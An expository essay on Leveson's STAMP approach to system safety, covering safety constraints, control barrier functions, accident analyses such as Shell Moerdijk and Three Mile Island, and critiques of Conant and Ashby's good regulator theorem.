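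Some real systems probably are weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, particularly those with many feedback loops and delays. Leveson warns that it is quite easy to build software whose behavior nobody can determine under all conditions. This seems to conflict with the remark that one can usually predict emergent behavior. The two are easier to reconcile if engineers do not have to predict everything. Which states a system will pass through can be weakly emergent even when the absence of one dangerous state follows directly from the design. For example, a planner may well need a simulation to forecast the traffic at a busy crossroads, but if the signals are wired so that both roads cannot have a green light at once, the planner can rule out that state without one.

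Leveson and her co-authors take roughly this position in *Beyond Normal Accidents*. They accept that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but say that engineers can prevent whole classes of accidents. Engineers also have an advantage over biologists because they choose the rules. Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which every cell is alive at the next step, whatever came before, so anyone can predict its behavior indefinitely. A good safety constraint makes a small part of a system's behavior predictable in the same way.

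So STAMP needs only the relational claim, the practical observation that large systems contain more relations than anyone will discover by testing parts, and hazards that are easier to derive than the system's full behavior. If analysts could find a hazard only by simulating every path to it, they would have little chance of finding it with diagrams and tables.

### Proving safety from the parts

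*Compositional verification*, a method from computer science, seems to contradict Leveson. Engineers prove something about each component separately, then combine the results into a proof about the whole system. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes the established form, assume/guarantee reasoning. Engineers prove that component A guarantees property *p* as long as its surroundings provide *q*, and that component B guarantees *q* as long as its surroundings provide *p*. Under certain technical conditions, A and B together guarantee both. If this works for safety, it is hard to see why engineers couldn't assess safety one component at a time.

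The reactor makes a good test. Give each valve its own controller and a contract:

- The catalyst controller opens its valve only if the water valve is open.
- The water controller closes its valve only if the catalyst valve is closed.

Two teams can check these contracts independently. If the plant starts with both valves closed, it can reach the hazardous state only if the catalyst valve opens while the water valve is closed, or the water valve closes while the catalyst valve is open. Each contract forbids one of these changes, so the plant appears safe.

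The two contracts are not quite enough to prove the system safe. Suppose the water is on and the catalyst valve is closed. The catalyst controller detects that the water is on and opens its valve. At the same instant, the water controller detects that the catalyst valve is closed and closes its own. Both controllers have satisfied their contracts, but the reaction is running without cooling. The proof needs a further condition, such as a rule that the valves never move at the same time. Such conditions are easy to overlook because they belong to neither component.

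Leveson's defenders can also point out that the contracts already contain the system-level constraint, so the proof does not derive safety from the parts considered alone. An engineer who studied only a catalyst valve could not tell that it should stay closed until some other valve has opened. Somebody had to look at the whole reactor, notice the hazardous combination, and divide the resulting constraint into a rule for each controller. Rushby would probably accept this. He writes that most notions of safety emerge from the interactions of many components, and that teams working in ignorance of each other need luck or "unusual prescience" to choose contracts that fit.

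The reply is good, but it implies that once the contracts exist, a team can check its component without looking at the rest of the plant, and can reuse it in any plant that meets the assumptions. Leveson's claim that one cannot assess a single component's safety in isolation is therefore true of finding the constraint, but too strong about checking that a component meets it.

Software can help find the assumptions. Rushby's example is a *self-checking pair*, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker passes on the result only if they agree. He used a model checker, a program that searches a design for behavior that violates a stated property, to find cases where the pair delivers a wrong result without raising an alarm. Each time it found one, he added an assumption to exclude that case and ran the search again, ending with four assumptions.

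In one case, both processors work correctly, but the wiring that should give them the same input gives them two different wrong ones, and their answers happen to agree. For instance, if the processors square their input and receive 3 and −3 instead of 2, both answer 9, and the checker detects no fault. Rushby's remedy is to have the processors send the checker their inputs as well. No comparison within the pair can reveal the error if both processors receive the same wrong input, so he leaves that case to the people who build the pair into a larger system.

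Rushby calls the discovery of assumptions and the analysis of hazards two sides of the same coin. This brings his method closer to Leveson's than the word "compositional" suggests. The model checker needed a definition of a wrong result before it could search for one, just as an analyst using STAMP has to begin with a list of losses and hazards.

What the system must avoid may be hard to state in terms that apply to a component. Rushby credits Black and Koopman with the example of a self-driving car that must not collide with anything. The brakes deal only with pressure and wheel speed, and "collision" isn't defined in those terms. Black and Koopman suggest giving each component a local goal, so that the local goals and an unknown remainder, *X*, are together equivalent to the system's safety goal. *X* stands for whatever the local goals leave out, and engineers try to make it as small as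 possible. In the valve example, *X* would be the rule against moving both valves at once. Rushby thinks this approach oversimplifies how local goals combine when components interact, though it does at least remind engineers that something may be missing.

According to Rushby, verified components can still cause an accident together because nobody thought of a particular requirement or interaction. He mentions Concorde's tires and fuel tanks. In 2000, rubber from a burst tire struck the wing of an Air France Concorde, a fuel tank ruptured, and the aircraft crashed. A software engineer can stop two programs from writing to each other's memory, but a tire and a tank can affect each other even if no designer connected them.

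Partly for this reason, Rushby explains, the FAA certifies only complete airplanes and engines. But an engine is also a component of an airplane, so the practice does not support a strict rule that nobody can judge a part separately. Engineers may understand how engines affect the rest of an airplane well enough to write the conditions down, but elsewhere they often don't. In *Controlling interactions between components*, the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy tells developers of autonomous systems to ensure that interactions between components do not produce unsafe behavior. The guidance lists approaches for demonstrating this only as "To be determined".

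## Safety constraints and the levels of control that enforce them

Engineers can give each component a contract only after somebody has worked out what the whole system must avoid. STAMP expresses this as safety constraints. In the 2004 paper, Leveson describes a safety constraint as a relationship among system variables that holds in the non-hazardous states. One of her examples is that the power must never be on when the access door is open.

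A constraint differs from a goal. *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) points out that a chemical plant exists to produce chemicals, and that safety limits how it may do so. More production is usually better, but a plant either satisfies a constraint or does not. The article also calls safety constraints "control objectives", and the distinction depends partly on which system is being considered. Keeping the pressure down is a constraint on the plant, but it is the whole goal of a pressure relief system.

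### From a hazard to a rule for two valves

The batch reactor that overheated shows how engineers turn a hazard into a rule that a programmer can use. Leveson derives the rule in steps, most of which depend on a design decision.

1. The temperature in the reactor must stay below a certain level.
2. The designers decide to control the temperature with a water-cooled condenser, so water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst goes into the reactor.
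3. They decide to let software operate the valves, so the software must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open.
4. Both valves start out closed, so the software must open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

The later rules depend on how the designers chose to cool the reactor. A programmer who receives only the last rule cannot tell what it is for, or notice when it is too weak. In the accident, water was already flowing slowly when the computer froze the controls, so the rule would have helped only if "open" meant open far enough to remove the heat. The reaction also continues after the catalyst valve closes, so the water has to stay on until the reaction has died down.

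Safety constraints can conflict. Leveson's list of hazards for an automated train includes doors that open away from a platform and doors that passengers cannot open in an emergency between stations. If the designers simply forbade both, a train that caught fire in a tunnel would violate a constraint whether its doors opened or stayed shut. Leveson's constraints avoid this conflict by allowing the doors to open away from a platform only if the train has stopped and there is an emergency.

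### Ways to enforce a constraint

A company could enforce the rule about the power and the access door in several ways. Leveson describes the first two, and the others extend her example.

- **Physical design:** An electrician runs the circuit through the door, so that opening the door breaks the circuit.
- **Software:** A sensor detects that the door is open, and a program cuts the power.
- **Procedure:** A technician switches off the power and locks the switch before opening the door.
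- **Management:** A supervisor trains the technicians, gives them enough time to follow the procedure, and checks whether they do.
- **Law:** The state requires companies to guard such equipment and punishes those that don't.

Leveson calls the circuit through the door a *passive* control because it works by being there. Old railway signals worked the same way, with a weight that pulled the signal arm to "stop" if the cable broke. The sensor and program are an *active* control, which has to detect a condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before a loss occurs. Engineers often have good reasons to prefer active controls, which can weigh less, work over long distances and do more. But software removes many of the physical limits that used to keep designs simple, a problem Leveson calls "the curse of flexibility".

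The circuit through the door controls the power directly, whereas a law works through a company's managers and then a technician, any of whom may not do what it requires. Self-interest, another control on Leveson's list, can also weaken. She mentions one explanation of the financial crisis, that when investment banks went public, much of the risk moved to shareholders, who had little control over the people taking it.

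### The safe set

Control engineers have a mathematical way to ask whether a controller can enforce a constraint at all. Let *x* be the state of the system, meaning the values, such as pressures and valve positions, that determine what it can do next. The controller chooses an input *u* from the set *U* of commands available to it. The surroundings add a disturbance *w*, which the controller does not choose but which lies in a known set *W*. The state then changes according to

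*dx/dt = f(x, u, w)*.

The safe set *S* contains every state that satisfies the constraints, but some of these states lead unavoidably to a violation. For example, a car one meter from a wall and heading toward it at 100 kilometers an hour has not crashed, but it cannot stop in time. The engineer therefore needs a set *C* inside *S* where the controller can always keep the system. For every state in *C*, there must be some *u* that keeps the state in *C* for every disturbance *w* in *W*, because the controller chooses *u* without knowing *w*. If the system starts in *C*, it then stays safe for as long as *f* and *W* are accurate.

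A state can leave *C* only by crossing its boundary, so apart from some technical conditions, this can be checked at the boundary alone, without following every possible path. Let *h(x)* be a function that is positive inside *C*, zero on the boundary and negative outside. Wherever *h(x)* = 0, the controller must be able to stop the state from moving outward, which means it must have some *u* for which *dh/dt* ≥ 0 whatever the disturbance.

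A rule that applied only at the boundary would let the system race toward it and then demand a sudden stop. A *control barrier function* is a function *h* for which the controller can satisfy a condition throughout *C*, such as

*dh/dt ≥ −αh*,

where *α* is a positive constant. The closer the state is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. For example, suppose the pressure *p* in a vessel must not exceed 10 bar. Let *h* = 10 − *p*, and let *α* be 0.5 per minute. At 8 bar, the pressure may rise by at most 1 bar a minute. At 9 bar it may rise by 0.5 bar a minute, at 9.8 bar by 0.1, and at 10 bar not at all. A separate program can run the plant for profit, with the barrier condition overriding only those commands that would break the limit.

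Leveson usually states constraints in words. Leveson and Stephanopoulos come closer to the mathematics, though they do not define a safe set or prove that a controller can keep the system in one. Their controller needs constraints, measurements that show whether the constraints hold, inputs it can adjust, and models of the process and its disturbances. These correspond roughly to *S*, *x*, *u*, *f* and *w*. They report that engineers have good quantitative models of physical and chemical processes, but that models of human controllers lag "seriously behind". The mathematics therefore suits the machinery at the bottom of Leveson's hierarchy much better than the organizations above it.

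Some constraints link variables in distant parts of a plant. Leveson and Stephanopoulos recommend tracking how much material and energy enters and leaves whole sections of the plant. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, these balances moved in a dangerous direction for several hours, and no person or computer detected it. One tower had no sensor above its maximum permitted liquid level. Comparing the tower's inflow with its outflow could have shown that liquid was building up.

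### A pressure limit with delays

Delays make *C* smaller than *S*. Suppose again that the limit is 10 bar and the pressure can rise by at most 0.5 bar a minute. A computer reads the gauge once a minute. The relief valve takes 2 minutes to open after the computer's command, and then stops the rise.

If the computer does not trigger relief at one reading, the next reading comes a minute later, and the valve then takes two more minutes to open. In those three minutes the pressure can rise by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 bar, so the computer has to trigger relief at 8.5 bar or lower. The table compares this with a trigger at 9 bar, starting each case from a reading just below the trigger.

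| | Trigger at 8.5 bar | Trigger at 9 bar |
|---|---|---|
| Reading just below the trigger | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Next reading, when the computer gives the command | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| Pressure when the valve opens | 9.9 | 10.4 |

At 9.4 bar with the valve still closed, the vessel is within its limit, but the computer can no longer guarantee that it will stay there, so this state is in *S* but not in *C*.

The result depends on every number in the example. If the gauge may read 0.2 bar too low, the trigger has to drop to 8.3 bar. If the pressure can rise by 1 bar a minute, the trigger has to drop to 7 bar. If gas can form faster than the open valve releases it, an earlier trigger only delays the overpressure. The calculation allows for the worst disturbance in *W*, so it holds whether a disturbance in *W* is random or chosen by an opponent.

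### Constraints and penalties

A designer might instead have a program choose the pressure that maximizes a plant's profit minus a penalty for excess pressure, both in euros. Suppose the plant earns more per hour at higher pressure.

| Pressure | Revenue | Score with a penalty of 150 per bar over 10 | Score with a penalty of 250 per bar | Score with a penalty of 250 per bar after prices double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
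| 9 bar | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 bar | 1,100 | **1,100** | **1,100** | 2,200 |
| 11 bar | 1,300 | **1,150** | 1,050 | **2,350** |

With the smaller penalty, the program runs the plant at 11 bar because the extra 200 euros in revenue exceeds the 150-euro penalty. The larger penalty keeps it at 10 bar until the price of the product doubles, when the program returns to 11 bar although the danger has not changed. A constraint removes the last row from the table whatever the price of the product.

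Constraints have drawbacks too. The program still sets the pressure to 10 bar, right at the limit, so the engineer has to build any safety margin into the limit. And if a disturbance pushes the pressure to 11 bar, a constraint alone does not rank 11 bar as better than 12, so it can be useful to add a very large penalty that does.

Organizations also have to choose whether to treat safety as a constraint or as one goal to be traded against others. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority to take safety decisions out of the hands of program managers. Leveson lists several requirements for it. One is that technical decisions about safety must be independent of cost and schedule, which treats safety as a constraint. Another is that the final decision must openly consider both safety and the program's other concerns, which would again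 allow a manager to trade one against the other, as long as the trade was made openly.

### The safety control structure

Most constraints need several kinds of control at once, and somebody has to make sure that each one works. Leveson calls this arrangement the *safety control structure*. In her American example, Congress and the state legislatures are at the top, where they pass laws and fund agencies. Below them, regulators, courts, insurers, unions and industry associations put pressure on companies through regulations, certification, standards and the threat of lawsuits. Senior managers translate these pressures into company policy, and the managers below them turn the policy into work instructions. Operators and computers control the machinery.

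Feedback travels up through the levels. Operators read gauges and write logs and incident reports for their managers. Companies report to regulators, and legislators learn from hearings, lobbyists and accidents. Without this feedback, people at one level cannot know whether the level below is obeying the constraints, or whether the constraints are adequate.

STAMP has two hierarchies of control, one for developing a system and one for operating it. An aircraft manufacturer controls the design of an aircraft but not how airlines use it. It therefore has to tell the airlines what operating conditions it assumed, and the airlines have to report how the aircraft performs.

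Several organizations may also share responsibility for a single hazard. The designers of a chemical plant can try to prevent a toxic release, while the local government controls how close people may live to the plant and how they would evacuate. Overlapping responsibilities can be dangerous. Before two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, an air traffic controller and an automatic collision avoidance system, both meant to keep aircraft apart, gave the pilots conflicting instructions.

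Leveson thinks this kind of control can be flexible and need not come from the government. She would prefer companies to take responsibility themselves, because they directly control design and operations. A higher level may also set an objective and let the level below decide how to meet it, but the higher level must then check the results. According to Leveson, the official reports on the losses of Mars Polar Lander, Mars Climate Orbiter and a Milstar satellite all attribute them partly to a poor transition from close oversight to looser management.

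The delays in these loops can be much longer than the three minutes in the pressure example. A new safety standard may take years to write, by which time the technology has changed. Fast feedback may also be rough. Operators of a public water supply can quickly measure how much chlorine is left in the water, which hints at contamination, but they have to wait longer for a more accurate analysis of samples. A common remedy is to let people at lower levels act on their own, since they get information sooner.

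Parts of the structure may also change at different speeds. In 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The F-15 pilots were using new jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. The pilots also had older equipment that would have worked, and had orders to use it with other types of friendly aircraft, but not with the Black Hawks.

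### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

On June 3, 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* examines the controls that should have prevented the explosion. She relied mainly on the Dutch Safety Board's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), and filled in Shell's organization from its website and her general knowledge of the industry. She says her diagram of the company almost certainly does not match the real one. The analysis is therefore better as an illustration of the control structure than as a test of it.

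The reactor was part of a unit that helped make styrene, an ingredient of plastics. Workers had replaced the small catalyst pellets and were restarting the unit. To prepare the new pellets, they had to wet them thoroughly with liquid ethylbenzene while heating the unit.

**Physical controls.** The flow of nitrogen was too low and the flow of ethylbenzene was unsteady, so some of the pellets in the second reactor stayed dry. That reactor needed about 22 tons of ethylbenzene an hour, but twice in the last hour it received almost none. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, and the dry zones had too little liquid to carry the heat away. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect these hotspots. As the hotspots grew hotter, another reaction began to produce gas.

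Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level. An automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded, followed 20 seconds later by a separation vessel. Burning pellets hit two workers, and some debris landed 800 meters away.

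Leveson concludes that no physical control failed until the vessels burst. As with the train doors, two constraints conflicted: liquid must not reach the flare, but gas must be able to. The automatic system enforced one at the expense of the other. The relief devices had a different problem, which was that the pressure rose faster than their designers had allowed for. In the terms of the safe-set calculation, the actual disturbance lay outside *W*.

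**Operational controls.** In her 2026 article, Leveson describes a process control computer that engineers had configured for normal production. It gave operators little help during startup and did not stop the process when the temperature and pressure became unsafe. The operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat. They also took the alarms and pressure swings for a normal part of startup. Their work instructions left out the nitrogen flow.

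**Management controls.** Operators without the necessary experience had written these instructions, and no safety specialist had reviewed them. Managers had also staffed the startup with people who lacked the qualifications required in the plant's own safety report.

Everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. KIVI, the Dutch engineering society, traces this belief to a 1977 test at 130°C with the catalyst then in use. Shell later changed the catalyst, but according to Leveson nobody repeated the test, even though the change had led to similar incidents at other Shell plants. Shell had procedures for reviewing changes but did not use them effectively. The accident summary by IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, calls for a rigorous review before any change to a plant or its procedures. It also calls for procedures to state the limits on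 key operating variables, which would give operators constraints they could check.

Dutch regulators relied on companies to identify their own shortcomings, partly because the regulators had limited resources. At annual inspections, they checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper and made a few spot checks on whether Shell followed them. They either did not notice or did not react when Shell departed from its own safety management system.

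NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019) reports that, five years after the explosion, a court in Den Bosch fined Shell for breaking the Working Conditions Act and the Environmental Management Act. The case also covered a separate leak of toxic gas. According to Meijer's *Dutch Court Orders Shell to Pay $2.8 mln Fine* (2019), the court said that the danger justified "a significant punishment". A fine is a penalty in an objective, so a company can weigh 2.5 million euros against the cost of extra tests and slower startups. A regulator's power to block the unit's restart until Shell had tested the new catalyst would work more like a constraint.

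### Risk as the power of the controls

In her 2026 article, Leveson defines risk by "the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints on system behavior". Engineers usually define it by the probability of a failure and the severity of its consequences.

An engineer can calculate this power for the pressure vessel. With a trigger at 8.5 bar, the controls can handle pressure rises of up to 0.5 bar a minute. If the valve opened in one minute instead of two, they could handle 0.75 bar a minute. With the slower valve and a trigger at 7 bar, they could handle 1 bar a minute. The engineer can compare these options without estimating how often anything breaks.

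The obvious objection is that this definition gives no probability. A company deciding whether to buy the faster valve would want to know how often the pressure is likely to rise by more than 0.5 bar a minute. An insurer needs a similar estimate to set a premium, and a regulator needs one to decide which of a hundred plants to inspect first.

Part of the answer, according to Leveson, is that the usual probabilities leave out design errors. At Moerdijk, people thought a runaway reaction was impossible, so they would presumably have given it a probability close to zero. But the same belief could have led them to misjudge the power of the controls, since the relief devices may have looked adequate for the reactions they expected. Choosing *W* also involves probability, because no vessel can withstand every conceivable disturbance and somebody has to decide which ones are too unlikely to design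 for.

The power of the higher-level controls is much harder to measure. For example, nobody can express the effect of an annual inspection in bar per minute. STAMP attributes every accident to inadequate control, so any accident shows that the controls were too weak, but a company needs to know this before one happens.

Leveson suggests monitoring the assumptions behind a design. At Moerdijk, for example, a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have shown Shell that the 1977 test no longer applied. That would have given the company a reason to repeat the test before heating the reactor, even without an estimate of how likely an explosion was.

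## The controller's model of what it controls

The operators at Moerdijk added heat because they thought the reactor was starting up too slowly and that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. If they had been right, adding heat would have been sensible. In STAMP, a controller's beliefs about the state and workings of what it controls are its *process model*. Leveson argues that when the components work and an accident still happens, it is usually because some controller's process model did not match the process.

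### Four conditions for control

Leveson takes four conditions for control from Ashby:

1. The controller has a goal. In STAMP, this is to enforce its safety constraints.
2. The controller can affect the state of the system, for example through a valve or a motor.
3. The controller is, or contains, a model of the system.
4. The controller can find out the state of the system, for example through a gauge.

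These conditions require the controlled process to respond to commands and to be observable. They leave open whether it has a goal too.

A process model covers how the variables should relate to one another, what their values are now, and how the process can change. A thermostat's model can be as small as the temperature the room should have, the temperature it has now, and a rule that heating raises the temperature. If the setting is 20°C and the sensor reads 18°C, the thermostat turns on the heater. When later readings update the current temperature to 20°C, it turns the heater off. Air traffic control and oil refinery management need models with far more variables. A refinery manager has to know the condition of the safety equipment, how well the staff are trained, and whether they follow the safety requirements.

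Leveson sometimes writes that software "thought" something, but a program's model consists of stored values and the instructions that use them, so an engineer can read it directly. A person's mental model is harder to inspect. People who supervise a computer need a model of the computer as well as of the process. The Cali pilots, for example, knew which beacon they wanted but did not understand how the flight computer labeled beacons. Software that only advises a person also needs an accurate model. Leveson rejects the common argument that, because such software does not issue the commands itself, it is not critical to safety.

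Controllers usually infer the state of the process from measurements. The collision avoidance system on airliners, for example, estimates the distance to another aircraft from the round-trip time of a radio message. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond timing error changes the estimate by 150 meters. The controller's model has to be good enough for it to keep the process within its constraints, but Leveson does not expect any model to be complete.

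### How a control loop goes wrong

Leveson's 2004 paper classifies the flaws that can let a process become hazardous. The table gives an example of each main kind.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody identified the hazard | Shell did not expect ethylbenzene to react with the new catalyst |
| The control algorithm does not enforce the constraint | Engineers assumed that pacemaker patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office during programming, but doctors later gave pacemakers to children |
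| The process model is wrong | The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring in the belief that the car deck doors were shut |
| Several controllers coordinate poorly | Two departments of a steelworks each waited for the other to repair a signal |
| The process does not carry out the command | A valve jams, or the command gets lost on the way |
| Feedback is missing, wrong or late | The map display at Cali left out beacons behind the aircraft |

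"Algorithm" here includes the procedures that people follow. An algorithm that was once adequate can become unsafe when something else changes, as happened with the pacemakers and the Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5. The French psychologist Jacques Leplat called this *asynchronous evolution*. It contributed to the loss of contact with the solar observatory SOHO in 1998, after somebody changed what a procedure did without telling the operators.

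Delays can also mislead a controller whose information was correct when it arrived. If feedback is slow, the controller has to predict when its last action will take effect. Someone who turns up the hot water in a shower and feels no change may turn it up again, then get scalded when both adjustments take effect.

In her 2011 book, Leveson rearranged the classification, adding wrong or missing instructions from a higher level and treating bad feedback mainly as a cause of faulty process models. The categories overlap in both versions. The batch reactor's computer, for example, had a bad algorithm, because it froze the valves whatever the reaction was doing. An analyst could equally say that its process model was incomplete, because it took no account of whether a reaction had started. The overlap hardly matters to an investigator who uses the list as a set of questions, but it matters more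 for Leveson's claim that mismatched process models are the most common explanation, since any count would depend on where the analyst filed such cases. She supports the claim with examples, but once the outcome is known, almost any wrong command looks like the result of a wrong belief.

### Two signals that misled their controllers

Mars Polar Lander's software probably mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the descent engines. In this account, the software had the right goal and the engines responded to the command, but the rule for inferring the craft's position from the signal was wrong. Leveson presents the account as fact, but investigators could call it only the most probable cause because the lander sent no data during its descent.

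At Three Mile Island, a relief valve opened to relieve pressure and stuck open when its power went off. A light in the control room showed whether the valve had power, but the operators took it to show whether the valve was open. When the light went out, they believed the valve was closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Leveson's 2004 paper describes accidents of this type, including Three Mile Island, as cases in which operators command a valve to open and wrongly believe that it has, but at Three Mile Island the operators wrongly believed that the valve had closed.

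Like the lander's sensors, the light worked as its designers intended. A more reliable light would still have misled the operators. They needed a sensor that detected the valve's position.

Leveson connects such mistakes to the distance between operators and machinery. People who worked beside a machine could hear it, feel it vibrate, and often see what it was doing. A train driver could tell even from the flicker of a gauge that the engine valves were moving and that the gauge was connected. In a remote control room, operators see only what the designers chose to display. A designer who never imagines that a valve could stick open has little reason to provide a signal for it, so operators may be unable to see a hazard that the designers overlooked.

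### The Black Hawk shootdown

The F-15 pilots who shot down the two Black Hawks over Iraq, killing all 26 people on board, had incorrect process models. They believed the friendly helicopters were hostile. The incompatible radios kept the pilots from correcting the mistake, but other people were also responsible for knowing which aircraft were in the area.

An aircraft surveillance officer thought she had to track and identify aircraft only south of the 36th parallel. The air traffic controller responsible for the area north of that line thought she was doing it there too, and relied on her. Each had a wrong model of what the other was doing. Leveson uses this case to illustrate the danger of overlapping control, where two controllers influence the same process, but it is closer to a gap, because the overlap the controller believed in did not exist.

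The organizations above them made such misunderstandings more likely. An Army base controlled the helicopters' flights, while an Air Force base controlled everything else in the airspace. The nearest commander over both was far up the hierarchy. The helicopters usually flew near the edges of the no-fly zone, where the procedures for handling aircraft were vague. Someone important to communication between the two services had also left.

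Leplat suggested that accidents are most likely where the responsibilities of two controllers overlap or meet. He cited a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of the technical incidents that damaged equipment happened in areas where groups worked together, although these areas were only a small share of all work areas. The Milstar satellite was lost in a similar way to the Black Hawks. A typing error in the data for its launch rocket went unnoticed because each group of testers assumed that another group had tested the software with the real data.

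When two controllers control the same process, both act, and their actions may conflict. During an approach to Bangalore, the pilot of an Airbus A320 switched off his flight director, an aid that shows pilots how to steer, and assumed that the copilot would do the same. The copilot left his on, so the aircraft entered a descent mode in which the automatic throttle did not maintain its speed. This contributed to a crash short of the runway.

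### What the good regulator theorem proves

These accidents show that a wrong model can lead a controller into disaster. Leveson also claims more generally that every controller must have a model, citing Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). The paper's result, known as the good regulator theorem, is much weaker than the title.

Conant and Ashby consider a system that can be in various states *s*, each with a fixed probability. A regulator responds with an action *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which they measure by the entropy

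*H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)*.

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more spread out. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its actions by a mapping from *S* to *R*, so it has exactly one response to each state of the system.

To see why, suppose a regulator responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only if the outcome stays the same. Such variation serves no purpose, so the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the same way.

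This has little to do with safety, as a cooling system shows. Suppose the heat load is 1, 2 or 3 units with equal probability, and the regulator can set the water flow anywhere from 0 to 3 units. The temperature in degrees is 60 + 10 × (load − flow), and the safety constraint is that it must not exceed 65.

| Regulator | Temperature at loads 1, 2 and 3 | Entropy in bits | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
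| Sets the flow equal to the load | 60, 60, 60 | 0 | Yes |
| Same, but at load 2 tosses a coin between flows of 1 and 2 | 60, 60 or 70, 60 | 0.65 | No |
| Sets the flow one unit below the load | 70, 70, 70 | 0 | No |
| Always sets the flow to 3 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.58 | Yes |

The theorem correctly rules out the coin toss. But under its definition, the regulator that always lets the reactor overheat by the same amount is optimal, because its outcome never varies. The regulator that leaves the water fully on is far from optimal, even though it always satisfies the constraint and needs no information about the load.

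"Must be a model" is also an exaggeration. Conant and Ashby say that some optimal regulators are not models, but that these are more complex than necessary. They count a regulator as a model if the system's state determines what the regulator does. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that a regulator that does the same thing in every state can meet this condition, which makes their use of "model" too broad.

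John Wentworth makes a related objection in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), saying that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. The proof lets the regulator respond directly to the true state of the system. A regulator with perfect information about the state does not need to work it out. The theorem therefore leaves out the task for which a controller would need a model, and which the operators at Three Mile Island got wrong.

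The theorem also fits feedback awkwardly. In a comment on the 2024 explanation, Richard Kennaway objects that a thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, and not the weather that disturbs it. Conant and Ashby say that their theorem covers this case too, but they consider feedback an inferior form of regulation because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. They prefer regulators that detect the cause, such as a cow that senses a cold wind at its skin and starts producing heat before its blood cools. Another commenter replies that one can divide the feedback loop into small time steps and apply the theorem to each. Kennaway answers that precise temperature controllers work from the measured temperature alone, without any model of the surroundings. These controllers may not be optimal, as the other commenter points out, but a controller doesn't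 have to be optimal to be safe.

The slogan remains in use despite these criticisms. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper about consciousness, presents it as the content of the theorem. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) is more careful and calls the theorem's premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings."

### Attempts to repair it

Wentworth proves a version in which the regulator really must store a model. It receives some information early, has to decide what to keep, and learns only later which problem it will face. An operator starting a shift is in roughly this position. The operator reads the log, remembers part of it, and hours later an alarm shows which part matters. Wentworth's result requires four conditions:

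- The regulator must make the best possible decisions.
- Information must arrive at different times, so that the regulator has to store some of it.
- Storage must be costly, so that the regulator keeps no more than it needs.
- The later problems must be varied enough that any difference in what the early information implies about the system would change the best decision in at least one of them.

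The regulator then has to store the probability of each state of the system given the early information, or something equivalent, which is a model in the ordinary sense. The argument makes it plausible that a controller facing many different situations needs a fairly rich model, but real controllers rarely meet its conditions exactly. Operators do not make perfect decisions, and a plant's computer usually has room to store data it will never use.

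Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take an approach closer to STAMP. They count a regulator as good if there is some set of acceptable states that the regulator and its surroundings never leave once inside, even if the regulation isn't optimal. This set is much like *C*, the set of states in which a controller can keep a system safe, except that the controller's rule for choosing actions is already fixed.

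For each internal state of the regulator, an observer can list the states of the surroundings that may occur with it inside that set. Virgo and colleagues show that the observer can treat this list as the regulator's beliefs. When a sensor reading changes the regulator's internal state, the list changes too, and the new list includes every possibility consistent with the earlier list and the reading. So every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, at least in the deterministic, step-by-step systems that the proof covers.

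But the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore only one "belief", which never changes. The regulator that leaves the water fully on has the same kind of trivial model, whereas a detective who eliminates suspects has a nontrivial one. Because of cases like the doorstop, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator must begin by making a model.

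Control theory has a more rigorous result, the *internal model principle*. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states it, under certain conditions a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a heat load that rises and falls every 24 hours, for example, the controller must contain something that can produce the same rhythm. But safety rarely requires perfect cancellation. A vessel with a limit of 10 bar is as safe at 6 bar as at 5, so its controller may let the pressure drift.

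### What STAMP needs from the model condition

STAMP analysts can rely on a simple engineering observation instead of the theorem. A controller that chooses actions based on its estimate of the process's state can choose a dangerous action when that estimate is wrong. Analysts can check this in a particular case by reading the program or asking the operator, even if the controller is not optimal.

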